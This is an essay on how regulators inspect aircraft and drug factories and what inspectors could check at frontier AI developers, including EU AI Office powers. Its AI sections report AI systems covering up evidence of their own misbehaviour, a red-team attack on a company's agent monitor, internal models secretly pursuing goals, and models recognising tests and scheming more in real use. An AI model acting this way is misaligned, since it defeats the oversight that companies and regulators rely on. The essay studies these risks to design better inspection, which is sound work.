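The FAA grounded 171 MAX 9s the next day. It sent about two dozen inspectors to Boeing and half a dozen to Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselage, for a six-week audit. Boeing failed 33 of 89 product audits, each covering one aspect of production, and Spirit failed 7 of 13, according to an FAA presentation that The New York Times obtained. At Spirit, the auditors watched mechanics use a hotel key card to check a door seal. These problems were easy to see once inspectors were on the factory floor. Michael Whitaker, then head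 of the FAA, told senators in June 2024 that the agency had been too hands-off and had relied too heavily on paperwork audits.

The NTSB concluded in 2025 that Boeing had failed to train, guide and supervise its workers adequately. It also faulted the FAA, whose audits had not made Boeing fix repeated problems with its records of removed parts.

### The production cap

In January 2024 the FAA also limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month, a step that Catchpole and Shepardson (2026), in *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*, call unprecedented. The FAA has since raised the limit and handed back the authority it had taken from Boeing:

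| Date | Monthly limit on 737 MAX production | Who issues MAX airworthiness certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2019 grounding | None | Boeing |
| From 2019 | None | FAA |
| January 2024 | 38 | FAA |
| September 2025 | 38 | FAA and Boeing, in alternate weeks |
| October 2025 | 42 | FAA and Boeing, in alternate weeks |
| May 2026 | 47 | FAA and Boeing, in alternate weeks |
| July 2026 | 47 | Boeing |

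The cap gave the FAA leverage that its fines did not. *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production* (Yamat and Funk, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the agency sought $3.1 million in fines for a series of alleged violations around the time of the blowout. That is a small fraction of the price of one 737. A cap that holds back even a few aircraft a month costs Boeing far more, and the company could get it raised only by satisfying inspectors. Before each increase, the FAA reviewed the production lines and Boeing's performance on measures the two had agreed. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said in May 2026 that the Renton factory could not reach the 57 aircraft a month Boeing had once hoped for "with our current safety and quality processes", according to AviationPros. Boeing opened the extra line in Everett partly for this reason.

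It's hard to know how much of the improvement to credit to the cap. Output in 2024 was well below 38 a month anyway, because of the investigations and a strike that lasted almost eight weeks. Boeing didn't reach the limit until the second quarter of 2025. It also had its own reasons to avoid another accident.

Before fully restoring delegation, the FAA alternated weeks with Boeing in issuing certificates and found similar production quality in both sets of weeks. After eight months of data, it let Boeing issue all certificates for the 787 and the MAX. The comparison is reassuring about Boeing's final checks, though Boeing knew the FAA was making it. Final checks in general are less reassuring, because the FAA's own had failed to catch the missing bolts. The FAA's better argument for delegation is that, as FAA (2025) had planned, inspectors can now spend more time watching critical stages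 of assembly, when a missing bolt is still visible.

One of the violations behind the proposed fine is harder to reconcile with this confidence. The FAA alleged that a Boeing employee had pressured a member of the ODA unit to approve a 737 MAX that the member had judged non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. Two weeks later, the FAA announced that it would return some delegated authority to Boeing.

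A regulator may also hesitate to use its leverage on a company the country depends on. According to the Miami Herald, FAA head Bryan Bedford said in May 2026 that he was comfortable with Boeing producing 47 aircraft a month and expected more increases. "It's important for the country that Boeing is successful," he said.

### The seven questions

1. **Can officials get in without consent?** Yes. Companies that hold or seek a production certificate must let the FAA inspect their factories, records and aircraft, including work at suppliers.

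2. **Do they choose what to examine?** Partly. The FAA chooses which findings to keep and which parts of a factory to audit. It depends on the manufacturer to point out what is new in a design, and the 2020 act makes hiding this riskier without removing the dependence.

3. **Do they see raw records and the product itself?** Yes, but only a share of them. FAA pilots fly the aircraft and engineers witness tests, while many other findings reach the agency with a company employee's signature already on them.

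4. **Are visits unannounced or continuous?** Continuous at Boeing, where the FAA keeps inspectors on site. They were at Boeing before 2024 too, but spent too little of their time watching the work.

5. **Can they question staff?** Yes. Inspectors talk to mechanics, and part of their job is to check that employees can report problems without retaliation.

6. **Do they have enough competent people?** No, not to do the work alone, and delegation exists for this reason. The harder problem is having enough specialists to notice when the company's experts are wrong.

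7. **Can they stop the activity?** Yes, and the FAA has more ways to do it than the NRC. It can ground a fleet, refuse a certificate, cap production or take back delegated work, and since 2019 it has done all of these to Boeing except refuse a certificate outright.

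## What do drug inspectors look for at a manufacturing site?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves new medicines and inspects the factories that make them. Most proposals for an "FDA for AI" concern the approval, but the factory inspections are a better example of verification. Checking whether a tablet contains the right dose or will still work in two years requires laboratory tests that destroy it, so a company tests a small sample from each batch and relies on its records for the rest. Drug inspectors spend much of their time checking whether those records are true. They are government employees, and unlike the FAA at Boeing, the FDA doesn't let a company's own staff sign on its behalf.

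### The right to enter and the penalty for refusal

Section 704 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, printed in govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, lets FDA staff enter any factory, warehouse or laboratory where a company makes, tests or stores drugs. They must present their credentials and a written notice, and come at a reasonable time. They can examine anything on the site that bears on whether the company is breaking the law, including its records and manufacturing processes. They can't demand prices, financial data, most sales figures or personnel files, except those showing technical staff's qualifications.

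Companies seldom make the FDA go to court for access. Fleder, a Justice Department official, wrote that the agency sought warrants for only 12 of more than 20,000 inspections in fiscal year 1988. In 2012, Congress made it illegal to sell a drug if its maker delays, denies or limits an inspection, by classifying the drug as adulterated. That term usually means that a drug is contaminated or was made under poor conditions, but if a company keeps inspectors out, the FDA doesn't need to show that anything is wrong with the drug itself.

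The rule matters most abroad, because American officials can't force their way into a factory in India but can stop its products at the US border. *FDA inspections in 2025*, by the law firm Reed Smith, warns that companies that obstruct inspectors risk import bans and criminal penalties.

A company can break the rule even if it lets the inspector in. FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024) gives examples, such as leaving an inspector in a conference room without the documents she needs, or sending the staff home and telling her that the factory isn't producing anything. A company also limits an inspection if it deletes columns from a spreadsheet before handing it over, or locks the file so that nobody can search it. The FDA accepts reasonable explanations. For example, a company may keep an inspector out of a sterile area until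 she puts on protective clothing.

The FDA can also demand records before a visit or instead of one. This year it warned a Brazilian company that had not answered such a request, according to *FDA warns drugmakers for GMP and BIMO violations, records refusal*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

### Why inspectors come

GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) describes three main types of inspection. One of them, the pre-approval inspection, takes place before the FDA approves a new brand-name or generic drug. Inspectors check that the factory can make the drug properly and that the data in the company's application are authentic. The FDA may skip the visit if the factory has already passed an inspection for a similar or more complex product. In fiscal year 2025, the FDA carried out 156 inspections to support decisions on applications, according to its *Annual Report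 on Inspections of Establishments*. A revised guide for FDA staff puts more emphasis on risk and on alternatives to site visits (RAPS's *FDA revises compliance guide on pre-approval inspections*).

Routine surveillance inspections cover factories whose drugs are already on the market. The FDA ranks these factories by risk, considering how dangerous a faulty product would be, the factory's history of recalls and the time since its last inspection. Inspectors mostly examine the systems a factory uses for all its products, such as its laboratory and its controls on raw materials.

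In a for-cause inspection, the FDA follows up a specific suspicion, which might come from a patient's complaint, a whistleblower or the company itself. In December 2022 it began investigating contaminated eye drops that had caused blindness and deaths in the United States. It then inspected the Indian factory for the first time and found that the factory had not followed procedures to prevent contamination. The FDA had not done a pre-approval inspection because the drops were a type of over-the-counter product that companies may sell without its approval, and it had not done a routine surveillance inspection either.

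### One inspection from start to finish

Inspectors at an American drug factory look for leaks, dirty equipment and unlabelled containers. They also watch whether workers write down measurements as they make them or fill in the forms later. Inspectors may arrive unannounced. They show their credentials, give the manager a notice of inspection and ask for a short description of the site before walking through it. They may take photographs and samples. An experienced inspector might go to the laboratory first, before anyone has had time to tidy it.

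Next the inspectors choose which batches to examine, and the company has no say in the choice. They ask for complete lists of batches made, batches rejected, complaints received and occasions when something went wrong. If customers have complained about crumbling tablets, the inspectors can pull the records of those batches and a few others.

Inspectors compare each batch's reported test result with the raw data. The company's certificate might give the amount of the active ingredient as 99% of the labelled dose. This figure comes from a chromatograph, a machine that separates a sample into its chemicals and measures each one. The inspectors look at everything the machine ran that day and at its audit trail, the software's automatic log of who created, changed or deleted each result, and when. The audit trail might show that the laboratory tested the batch three times and that the first two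 results, both 91%, were below the permitted minimum.

The inspectors then ask the laboratory analyst what happened, preferably before her manager can influence her answer. The explanation may be innocent, such as a badly prepared sample, but the laboratory should have a record of how it established this. They might ask her to demonstrate the test and to show them who can delete files. If everyone in the laboratory shares one password, the audit trail can't show who deleted a result.

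Before leaving, the inspectors give the company a list of the problems they saw, called a Form 483. The list reflects their own judgement and is not yet a formal FDA finding, as IntuitionLabs' *FDA Form 483 and Warning Letter Statistics FY2016-FY2025* explains. The company has 15 working days to reply if it wants the FDA to consider its answer before deciding on further action. A good reply explains what caused each problem and whether it affected other batches, instead of only promising to retrain an analyst.

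FDA officials who were not at the factory read the inspectors' report and the company's reply, then put the inspection into one of three classes. "No action indicated" means they found nothing significant. "Voluntary action indicated" means they are leaving the company to fix the problems itself. If the class is "official action indicated", the FDA may refuse to approve new drugs from the factory until the company has fixed the problems.

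The FDA may also send a warning letter describing serious violations, which it normally publishes. It sent 105 warning letters about drugs in fiscal year 2024, according to RAPS. If the factory is abroad, the FDA can add it to an import alert, which allows border officials to detain its products without testing them. The company then has to show that it has solved the problem. If the factory is in the United States, the FDA can ask a court to seize drugs or order production to stop.

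### Discarded and repeated tests

The FDA defines data integrity as the completeness, consistency and accuracy of data. As with nuclear declarations, completeness is the hardest to check. A laboratory can report only accurate numbers and still mislead by leaving out the tests that failed.

Suppose a substandard batch has a one in five chance of passing a single test, because the sample contains better tablets or the measurement is slightly off. If the laboratory tests the batch five times, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If it reports only the pass, an official who reads the report sees a real test result but not the failures. Retesting is sometimes justified, because laboratories make mistakes. But in 1993, in a case against Barr Laboratories, a federal judge ruled that a company may not keep testing until it gets the answer it wants. It has to investigate the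 failure and keep the failing result on record.

Inspectors search audit trails for deleted files and look through the rubbish for discarded records. In November 2022, they found bags of torn and shredded documents at a factory run by the Indian company Intas. An analyst had poured acid over some of the laboratory's records. The factory had supplied about half of US cisplatin, a common chemotherapy drug. Intas stopped production there, and in 2023 hospitals had to ration the drug. The FDA arranged emergency imports from a Chinese manufacturer whose version it had not approved.

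Inspectors had found clear evidence that the records were unreliable, but acting on that evidence also harmed patients. That gives the FDA a reason to hesitate, just as the FAA may hesitate to act against Boeing.

Outside laboratories now do much of the testing for companies that sell drugs. In 2026 the FDA warned about laboratories that had falsified test data (RAPS's *This Week at FDA*). A drug company might pass on such data in good faith, so inspectors have to trace a result to the laboratory that produced it.

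### Ranbaxy

The best-known case of false drug records involved Ranbaxy, then India's largest drug company. To sell generic drugs in the United States, Ranbaxy had to send the FDA evidence of how long they lasted. This evidence comes from stability tests, in which a company stores samples at a set temperature and humidity and tests them every few months. Ranbaxy's reports gave test dates that appeared to follow this schedule.

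In 2004 Ranbaxy's head of research asked one of his managers, Dinesh Thakur, to check the data behind the company's applications around the world. Thakur's team found that the company had invented results for many products. His boss took the findings to the directors and soon resigned. Thakur left in 2005 and wrote to the FDA that August, at first under a false name.

FDA inspectors visited Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib factory in February 2006. They found a refrigerator holding samples that should have been in warmer, more humid storage, where drugs deteriorate faster. Ranbaxy later admitted that, at another factory in Dewas, it had done some stability tests weeks or months after the dates it reported. It also admitted that tests that should have been months apart took place on the same day or within a few days of each other. Consultants had told the company about manufacturing violations at both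 sites as early as 2003.

In September 2008 the FDA blocked imports of more than 30 drugs from the two factories, though it said it had no evidence of harm to patients. In 2009 it stopped reviewing applications that relied on data from Paonta Sahib. Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies in May 2013, including false statements to the FDA, and agreed to pay $500 million. Of this, $150 million was a criminal fine and forfeiture, and the rest settled civil claims. Thakur received about $49 million as a whistleblower. Prosecutors charged no individual executives.

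Visiting the site helped, because inspectors could check reported dates against the laboratory's own records, which nobody reading the applications in Washington could have done. But they knew where to look because an insider had told them, and three years passed between his first letter and the import ban. The penalty didn't immediately change the company's habits. In January 2014, inspectors at its Toansa factory found that staff had retested failed ingredients until they got acceptable results, and had not reported the failures. The FDA banned that factory's products within two weeks.

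### Too many factories

An inspector can find a great deal at a factory, but the FDA doesn't visit most factories in any given year.

| Fiscal year | Inspections in the US | Inspections abroad | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | | | About 1,700 | GAO |
| 2023 | 444 | 621 | 1,065 | GAO |
| 2024 | 432 | 540 | 972 | FDA |
| 2025 | 702 | 546 | 1,248 | FDA |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*. They cover only surveillance and for-cause inspections, so they may not be strictly comparable with the GAO's. Almost all of the increase in 2025 was in the United States. The report for 2025 was also the first to include medical gas factories, which might explain part of the rise. The FDA's catalogue lists 5,953 sites, so 1,248 inspections a year would be enough to visit each about once every five years, though the FDA visits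 riskier sites more often.

Some factories wait much longer for an inspection. In late 2016, GAO found about 1,000 foreign sites that the FDA might never have inspected. Citeline's *US FDA's Foreign Inspection Agenda* reported that the agency planned to clear this backlog. The pandemic then created another, and in September 2024 the Associated Press counted about 2,000 factories, most of them in the United States, that the FDA had not inspected since before the pandemic. According to RAPS, an FDA official said in March 2026 that the agency had not managed to do surveillance inspections every two years because it was concentrating on risk.

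Foreign factories have also had more time to prepare. The FDA usually arrives unannounced for routine inspections in the United States, but it has given foreign sites up to 12 weeks' notice, according to Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (Sweeney, 2025) gives practical reasons for the notice, such as getting visas and having the right staff and records available. These difficulties are real, but three months is also enough time for a company to repaint the factory and rewrite its records.

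Congress told the FDA to try unannounced inspections in India and China. By May 2024 the agency had done 94 in India and 16 in China under the trial, according to NSF's *US FDA* (2025). In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections to other countries. FDA (2026) reports that the unannounced share of inspections has risen from 47% to 87% at its India office and from 19% to 61% at its China office. The China figure is based on few inspections, since that office had done only 114 so far in the fiscal year, according to Lachman Consultants' *Inspectional Enterprise the FDA Is Building for Tomorrow* (2026). Still, the larger unannounced share greatly improves the quality of foreign inspections, even though their total number hardly changed between 2024 and 2025.

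The FDA has had trouble keeping its inspectors. The share of vacant drug inspector posts rose from 9% in November 2021 to 16% in June 2024, and some inspectors spend up to three quarters of their time travelling (GAO). In 2025 the government announced plans to cut about 3,500 FDA staff (GAO, *FDA's Oversight Responsibilities*). Its promise to spare inspectors did not cover their support staff. The FDA lost 65% of its travel and budget staff, according to Food Safety Magazine, so inspectors had to book their own flights and get their own visas, and many resigned. By March 2026 the agency had about 200 drug inspectors and planned to hire 45 more. GAO's recommendation that the agency address the travel and workload driving inspectors away was still open that month.

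To save visits, the FDA accepts some inspections by European regulators, who accept some of its own in return. It accepted 392 routine inspections in fiscal year 2025. This frees inspectors to go elsewhere, but all 392 were of sites in the European Union or the United Kingdom, and none were in India or China, which together have nearly 40% of the foreign factories that supply the United States. Regulators can also inspect factories together, but joint inspections of ingredient makers under one international programme recently fell by half, according to RAPS's *EMA reports on international API inspection sharing effort*.

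### The seven questions

1. **Can officials get in without consent?** Yes in the United States. Abroad they need cooperation, but a company that refuses loses the right to sell its drugs to Americans.

2. **Do they choose what to examine?** Yes. Inspectors pick the batches and records, and the subjects that the law puts off limits, such as prices, have little to do with whether a drug is safe.

3. **Do they see raw records and the product itself?** Yes, and this is where drug inspection is strongest. Inspectors can trace a reported result to the original measurement and look for the ones the company left out. They can also take samples of the drug.

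4. **Are visits unannounced or continuous?** Often unannounced, and increasingly so abroad, but never continuous. A factory that drifts from its procedures the week after an inspection may have years before the next one.

5. **Can they question staff?** Yes. Section 704 is mainly about places and records, but the FDA treats a company that keeps inspectors away from its employees as limiting the inspection.

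6. **Do they have enough competent people?** No. About 200 inspectors cover nearly 6,000 sites, and GAO found in 2024 that many of them were relatively inexperienced.

7. **Can they stop the activity?** Mostly. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug or block imports on its own authority, but it generally needs a court order to halt production at an American factory. It may also hold back when patients have no other source of the drug.

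## What could an inspector check at an AI company?

A drug inspector can trace the dose on a certificate back to the machine that measured it. An inspector at a frontier AI developer could trace a safety test result in much the same way, because the developer can record every question the model received and every answer it gave. Engineers also tend to log changes to a product so that they can undo any that break something.

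### Nine kinds of evidence

Brundage and colleagues list 37 kinds of information that an auditor might use, from a model's weights to casual conversations with employees. (The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model.) These nine would probably do the most to check what a company writes about safety:

| Evidence | What it would help to confirm |
|---|---|
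| Raw logs and transcripts of safety tests | The company ran the test, scored it correctly and reported every run |
| Identity of the tested model and the released one | Customers are using the model that passed |
| Safeguards on the live product | The filters work at the settings the company tested |
| Records of who has opened or copied the weights | Only the people the company names can take the model |
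| Training and computing logs | The company's list of its models is complete |
| Incident tickets | The company reported every incident it had to |
| Records of internal deployment | Which models employees use, since when, and what those models may do unsupervised |
| Minutes and emails about release decisions | The right people decided, with the test results in front of them |
| Staff interviews | People follow the written procedure |

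Test transcripts can show why a model scored low. A model might answer only 3% of the questions in a test of bioweapons knowledge. If the transcripts show that it refused the rest, a user who got around the refusals might get much more information from it.

An inspector could use computing logs to check whether a company has accounted for all the work its chips did. The chips can do a known amount of work in a month. If the training runs, experiments and customers on the company's list account for only 85% of that work, and few chips were idle, the inspector should ask what used the rest. The company might have left a model off the list. Brundage and colleagues point out that the gap might also come from poor bookkeeping, and they warn that this sort of accounting is technically difficult.

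Drug inspectors worry about employees falsifying records, and an inspector at an AI company would also have to worry about the AI doing so. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and that companies should protect their monitoring tools as critical to security. In a three-week exercise that METR reported the same month, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Before relying on a log, an inspector would need to know which people and models could have edited it.

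### Three levels of access

With query access, an evaluator can send a model questions and read its answers. This is enough to find many dangerous abilities, especially if the company also supplies a version that doesn't refuse requests, switches off the filters and lets the evaluator read the model's reasoning. But nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of possible questions, so the results depend heavily on how skilfully the evaluator chooses them (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). Query access is also unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off.

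An evaluator with access to a model's weights and internals can examine its calculations and retrain it. Retraining can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss, which gives a better estimate of the worst the model could do. But this access also increases the risk of a leak. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators work on site or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers.

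However, even complete access to one model doesn't reveal whether customers use that model, whether the company has a more dangerous one, or whether a manager overruled the safety team. To find out, an inspector needs access to the company's records and staff. METR had some of this access in 2025, when it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, answered written questions and let it interview key employees. But records and interviews can't reveal a dangerous ability that the company has never found.

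Outside evaluators have often had much less access. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute got less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice calls for at least 20 working days for most evaluations. In another case, OpenAI assured METR that the company's internal results did not contradict METR's findings, so METR was relying on the company's word, as an official who reads a system card does.

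Some questions require all three levels. The Decoder reported that, after a 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI platform Hugging Face, METR said independent investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. It also reported that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Checking one claim

Suppose a developer reports in its system card that the released product has the same safeguards it tested. The main safeguard is a filter, a smaller AI model that reads each request and blocks those about biological weapons. The developer also reports that the filter blocked 98% of dangerous requests in testing.

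An official who reads the card can check that it describes the filter, gives a result and agrees with the company's safety framework. She might notice that it doesn't give the date of the test. But she couldn't tell from the card if an engineer had loosened the filter a day later because it was blocking biology students.

An inspector could do the following:

1. Open the test logs and note the exact setup, including the version of the model, the version of the filter, how suspicious a request must look before the filter blocks it, and which tools the model could use.
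2. Watch an engineer call up the same settings on the live product, and compare them. She should repeat this for the app, the interface for programmers and any versions for particular customers.
3. Read the log of changes since the test, and look for an approval and a new test behind each important one.
4. Send some of the original dangerous requests from an ordinary customer account that the company can't identify as hers, and see whether the product still blocks about 98%. She can also compare the statistical pattern of the model's answers with that of the tested model.
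5. Draw records of real requests at random and check that the filter examined each one.
6. Ask the engineers on call when somebody last switched the filter off, and why.

The steps overlap because each can miss something. For instance, a company might send some customers to a different model at busy times. The settings in step 2 could look correct at eleven in the morning, but the records in step 5 would include evening requests. Step 4 matters most if the inspector suspects deception, because it relies least on what the company shows her.

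### How many records to draw

If a share *p* of the records is defective, a record drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* such records are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one defect is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose the filter failed to run on 2% of requests:

| Records drawn at random | Chance of catching at least one defect |
|---|---|
| 30 | 45% |
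| 100 | 87% |
| 149 | 95% |
| 300 | 99.8% |

Rarer defects require much larger samples. If the filter failed on only 0.1% of requests, the inspector would need to check about 3,000 records for a 95% chance of finding a failure. Even if 100 random records are all sound, she can be 95% confident only that the defect rate is below about 3%.

The formula assumes that the inspector recognises any defect she sees, but the inspectors at Davis-Besse did not. If she misses half of them, her chance of finding at least one in 100 records falls from 87% to 63%.

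Records that the company chooses give no such assurance. If it has logged a million requests and 2% of the records are defective, it could hand over thousands of the 980,000 sound ones without revealing a problem. A random draw also misses the problem if the company has left the defective records off the list. The inspector should therefore compare the length of the list with a separate count, such as the number of requests the company billed to customers.

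Inspectors of AI companies would have one advantage over drug inspectors, because software can check every record for something mechanical, such as whether the filter ran. Sampling matters more when a person must judge, for example, whether an answer would really have helped someone make a weapon.

### Fast changes and scattered sites

An aircraft design may stay largely unchanged for years after the FAA approves it, but an AI developer can change its product within weeks. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the findings no longer apply to the released version. An approval like a type certificate would therefore go out of date quickly.

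This is a reason to inspect more often. Brundage and colleagues propose examining a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, with extra reviews after events such as releases and incidents, and using software to monitor fast-changing settings continuously. Continuous monitoring should be easier at an AI company than at a nuclear plant. A resident inspector at a plant has to walk along a safety system to check its valves, whereas a program could compare every setting in an AI product with the approved one each hour.

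A developer's engineers may also work in one city while its models run in data centres in several countries, some of which belong to other companies. An inspector stationed at headquarters would learn little from watching staff at their computers. She would need access to the developer's computer systems more than an office there, and a right to records that cloud providers hold. She would still have to travel sometimes to interview people and to count chips, because a company's computing logs cover only the machines it discloses.

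Scattered sites would therefore change how inspectors work, but they wouldn't make inspection less useful. National borders are a bigger obstacle, as they are for the FDA in India and China. A regulator could do what the FDA does and block a company's sales in the regulator's country if the company refuses to let inspectors in.

### Models that only employees use

Most drugs can harm large numbers of people only after they go on sale. An AI model can do serious damage before its release, because employees may already have given it access to important systems. In 2026, models at several companies broke into outside systems during tests.

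In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them to customers. An internal model may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the public product, and the company may use it to build the next model. The researchers worry most about a model that secretly pursues its own goals while doing this work, since it could pass those goals on to the next model or weaken the research meant to catch it.

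This is already a practical concern. In mid-July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was one it used only internally. Outsiders know this because the company disclosed it in its risk report that August.

It is unclear whether the law covers such models. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed laws in the United States and the EU, and found that "deployment" in most of them could be read to include internal use. However, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that a company might escape the rules by describing a system that its staff use every day as research. It also identifies a circular problem. Regulators can't find out which internal systems exist without information that they could demand only if they already had oversight powers.

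*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report what their internal models can do, how staff use them, which safeguards apply and who is in charge. These reports would help a great deal when companies are honest. Computing logs and staff interviews are also very important because they could reveal a model that a company left out of its report.

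Internal deployment is probably the strongest reason to have inspectors, because customers and independent researchers can test a public model but not one used only inside the company. To check internal deployment, inspectors would have to arrive well before a model's release. There is precedent for this, since governments already restrict what companies may do with experimental aircraft, unapproved drugs and dangerous pathogens.

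### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a pump, an AI model may behave differently when an inspector is watching. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 records came from safety tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect sorting, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.

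A model's output doesn't always show that it has recognized a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic research that looked for signs of this recognition inside a model. The researchers found them in about 26% of problems from a well-known coding test, but in under 1% of real conversations. An evaluator who reads only the model's output would miss some of these cases.

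It is less clear how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. In experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, models took more covert actions when researchers suppressed their reasoning about being tested, and fewer when researchers added such reasoning. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues tried something similar on the answers of openly available models and found small effects at most. In the robot-control tests of *SayDo* (2026), one Chinese model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. That gap might exist because the most obviously dangerous tasks make a model both suspicious and careful.

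Even a moderate change in a model's behavior during testing could reverse a safety conclusion. In an example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of tests, below the company's limit of 10%. If being tested lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the model schemes in 25% of real use. They also prove that a score averaged over tests and real use can't reveal such a gap. In an equal mix of the two, a model that never misbehaves in tests but always does in real use has the same average as one that misbehaves half the time in both.

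At least one outside evaluator has declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). This is a serious problem for any regime that relies on query access. Other levels of access become more valuable as a result, because an inspector could look inside the model for signs of recognition, or compare its behaviour in tests with records of real use. But few real users ask for help with a nerve agent, so for some of the worst risks there may be hardly any records to compare.

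### No agreed measure of danger

The NRC can estimate how much a broken pump raises the chance of core damage, and the FAA limits how often a catastrophic failure may happen. Frontier AI has no comparable number. An inspector could confirm that a company ran a test properly and reported the right score, but still not know whether the score was low enough.

The lack of a measure weakens the case for inspection more than any other difference. Inspectors would struggle to separate serious findings from trivial ones, and companies could reasonably complain that the results depended on which inspectors visited. Critics made the same complaint about the NRC's assessments before it adopted its colour system.

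Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, think regulators should start anyway, with broad principles and close oversight of how companies apply them, and add more specific rules later. They reason that a regulator can judge whether a company's practices are adequate before it knows enough to write detailed instructions. They assume that regulators currently have limited expertise, which makes those judgements harder, so they want governments to build that expertise urgently.

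Experts can find some faults in a company's argument without an agreed danger threshold. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that AI would speed up AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the sample size, the wording of the questions and how the company interpreted the answers.

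Inspectors could check whether a company has kept its promises and whether its evidence supports its claims. Letting them block a release because they think a model is too dangerous is harder to justify, since two competent inspectors might disagree about the same results.

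## Can the EU AI Office inspect a frontier AI developer?

The EU's AI Office can demand a developer's model weights, but it can't enter the Californian laboratory where the developer trained them. In July 2026 it gained a right to enter company premises, though only those in the European Union, and this right concerns AI products more than the models inside them. By early December 2026 the AI Office had sent companies questions, but there was no public sign that it had used either power.

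The AI Act gives the AI Office different powers over models and systems. A model is what training produces, such as a version of GPT, and a system is a product that people use, such as ChatGPT.

### Powers over models

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The European Commission's online edition of the Act sets out the powers the Office now has.

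Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider, meaning a company that puts a model on the market, for the documents the Act requires it to keep and any other information needed to judge whether the provider is obeying the law. In the request, the Commission must give its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. The provider must answer, and remains responsible for a misleading answer even if its lawyers wrote it. The article is broad enough to cover raw test logs. But the provider gathers the files, so officials can't easily tell what is missing.

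Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then go ahead only if the company's answers under Article 91 were not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, such as a model helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. A formal alert from the Act's scientific panel can trigger a systemic-risk investigation, though the wording suggests that the AI Office doesn't have to wait for one.

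These conditions make an evaluation more like the FDA's for-cause inspections than like the baseline inspections that every nuclear plant receives. But the second ground is fairly wide, and if the AI Office wanted to evaluate every new frontier model, it could probably find a systemic risk to investigate in each.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to meet its basic duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, but it can ask for a model to be taken off the market whenever that is necessary and appropriate. If a provider offers to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter.

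Article 93 uses the word "request", but a company that ignores a request can be fined under Article 101. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. It also describes a lower maximum of 1% for companies that withhold information or refuse access to a model, but the text of Article 101 contains no such provision. A lower maximum for refusing would give a company with a serious violation to hide a reason to refuse.

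### The same access as an employee

In July 2026 the Commission adopted Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which sets detailed rules for evaluations and took effect on 10 August. Officials may demand a model's source code, its weights and access to the computers that host it. They may inspect and change the model's internal state while using it. Their access may equal or exceed what the provider gives its own employees. The provider must also remove technical limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation, and the Commission can specify how fast the model must respond.

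This is much more than the query access that outside evaluators often get, since officials could also retrain the model and study its internals.

The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of the officials' activity where necessary to protect the evaluation. If the provider could read the officials' questions, it could work out what they were looking for and tighten its filters on those subjects. The rule serves the same purpose as the ban on nuclear plant staff warning each other that an inspector has arrived, though it can't prevent the model from detecting the test.

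But this access probably covers only the model, not the rest of the company. An official could measure how often a filter fails, but these rules don't appear to let her read the emails in which managers decided to release the model anyway. She would need to make an information request for those.

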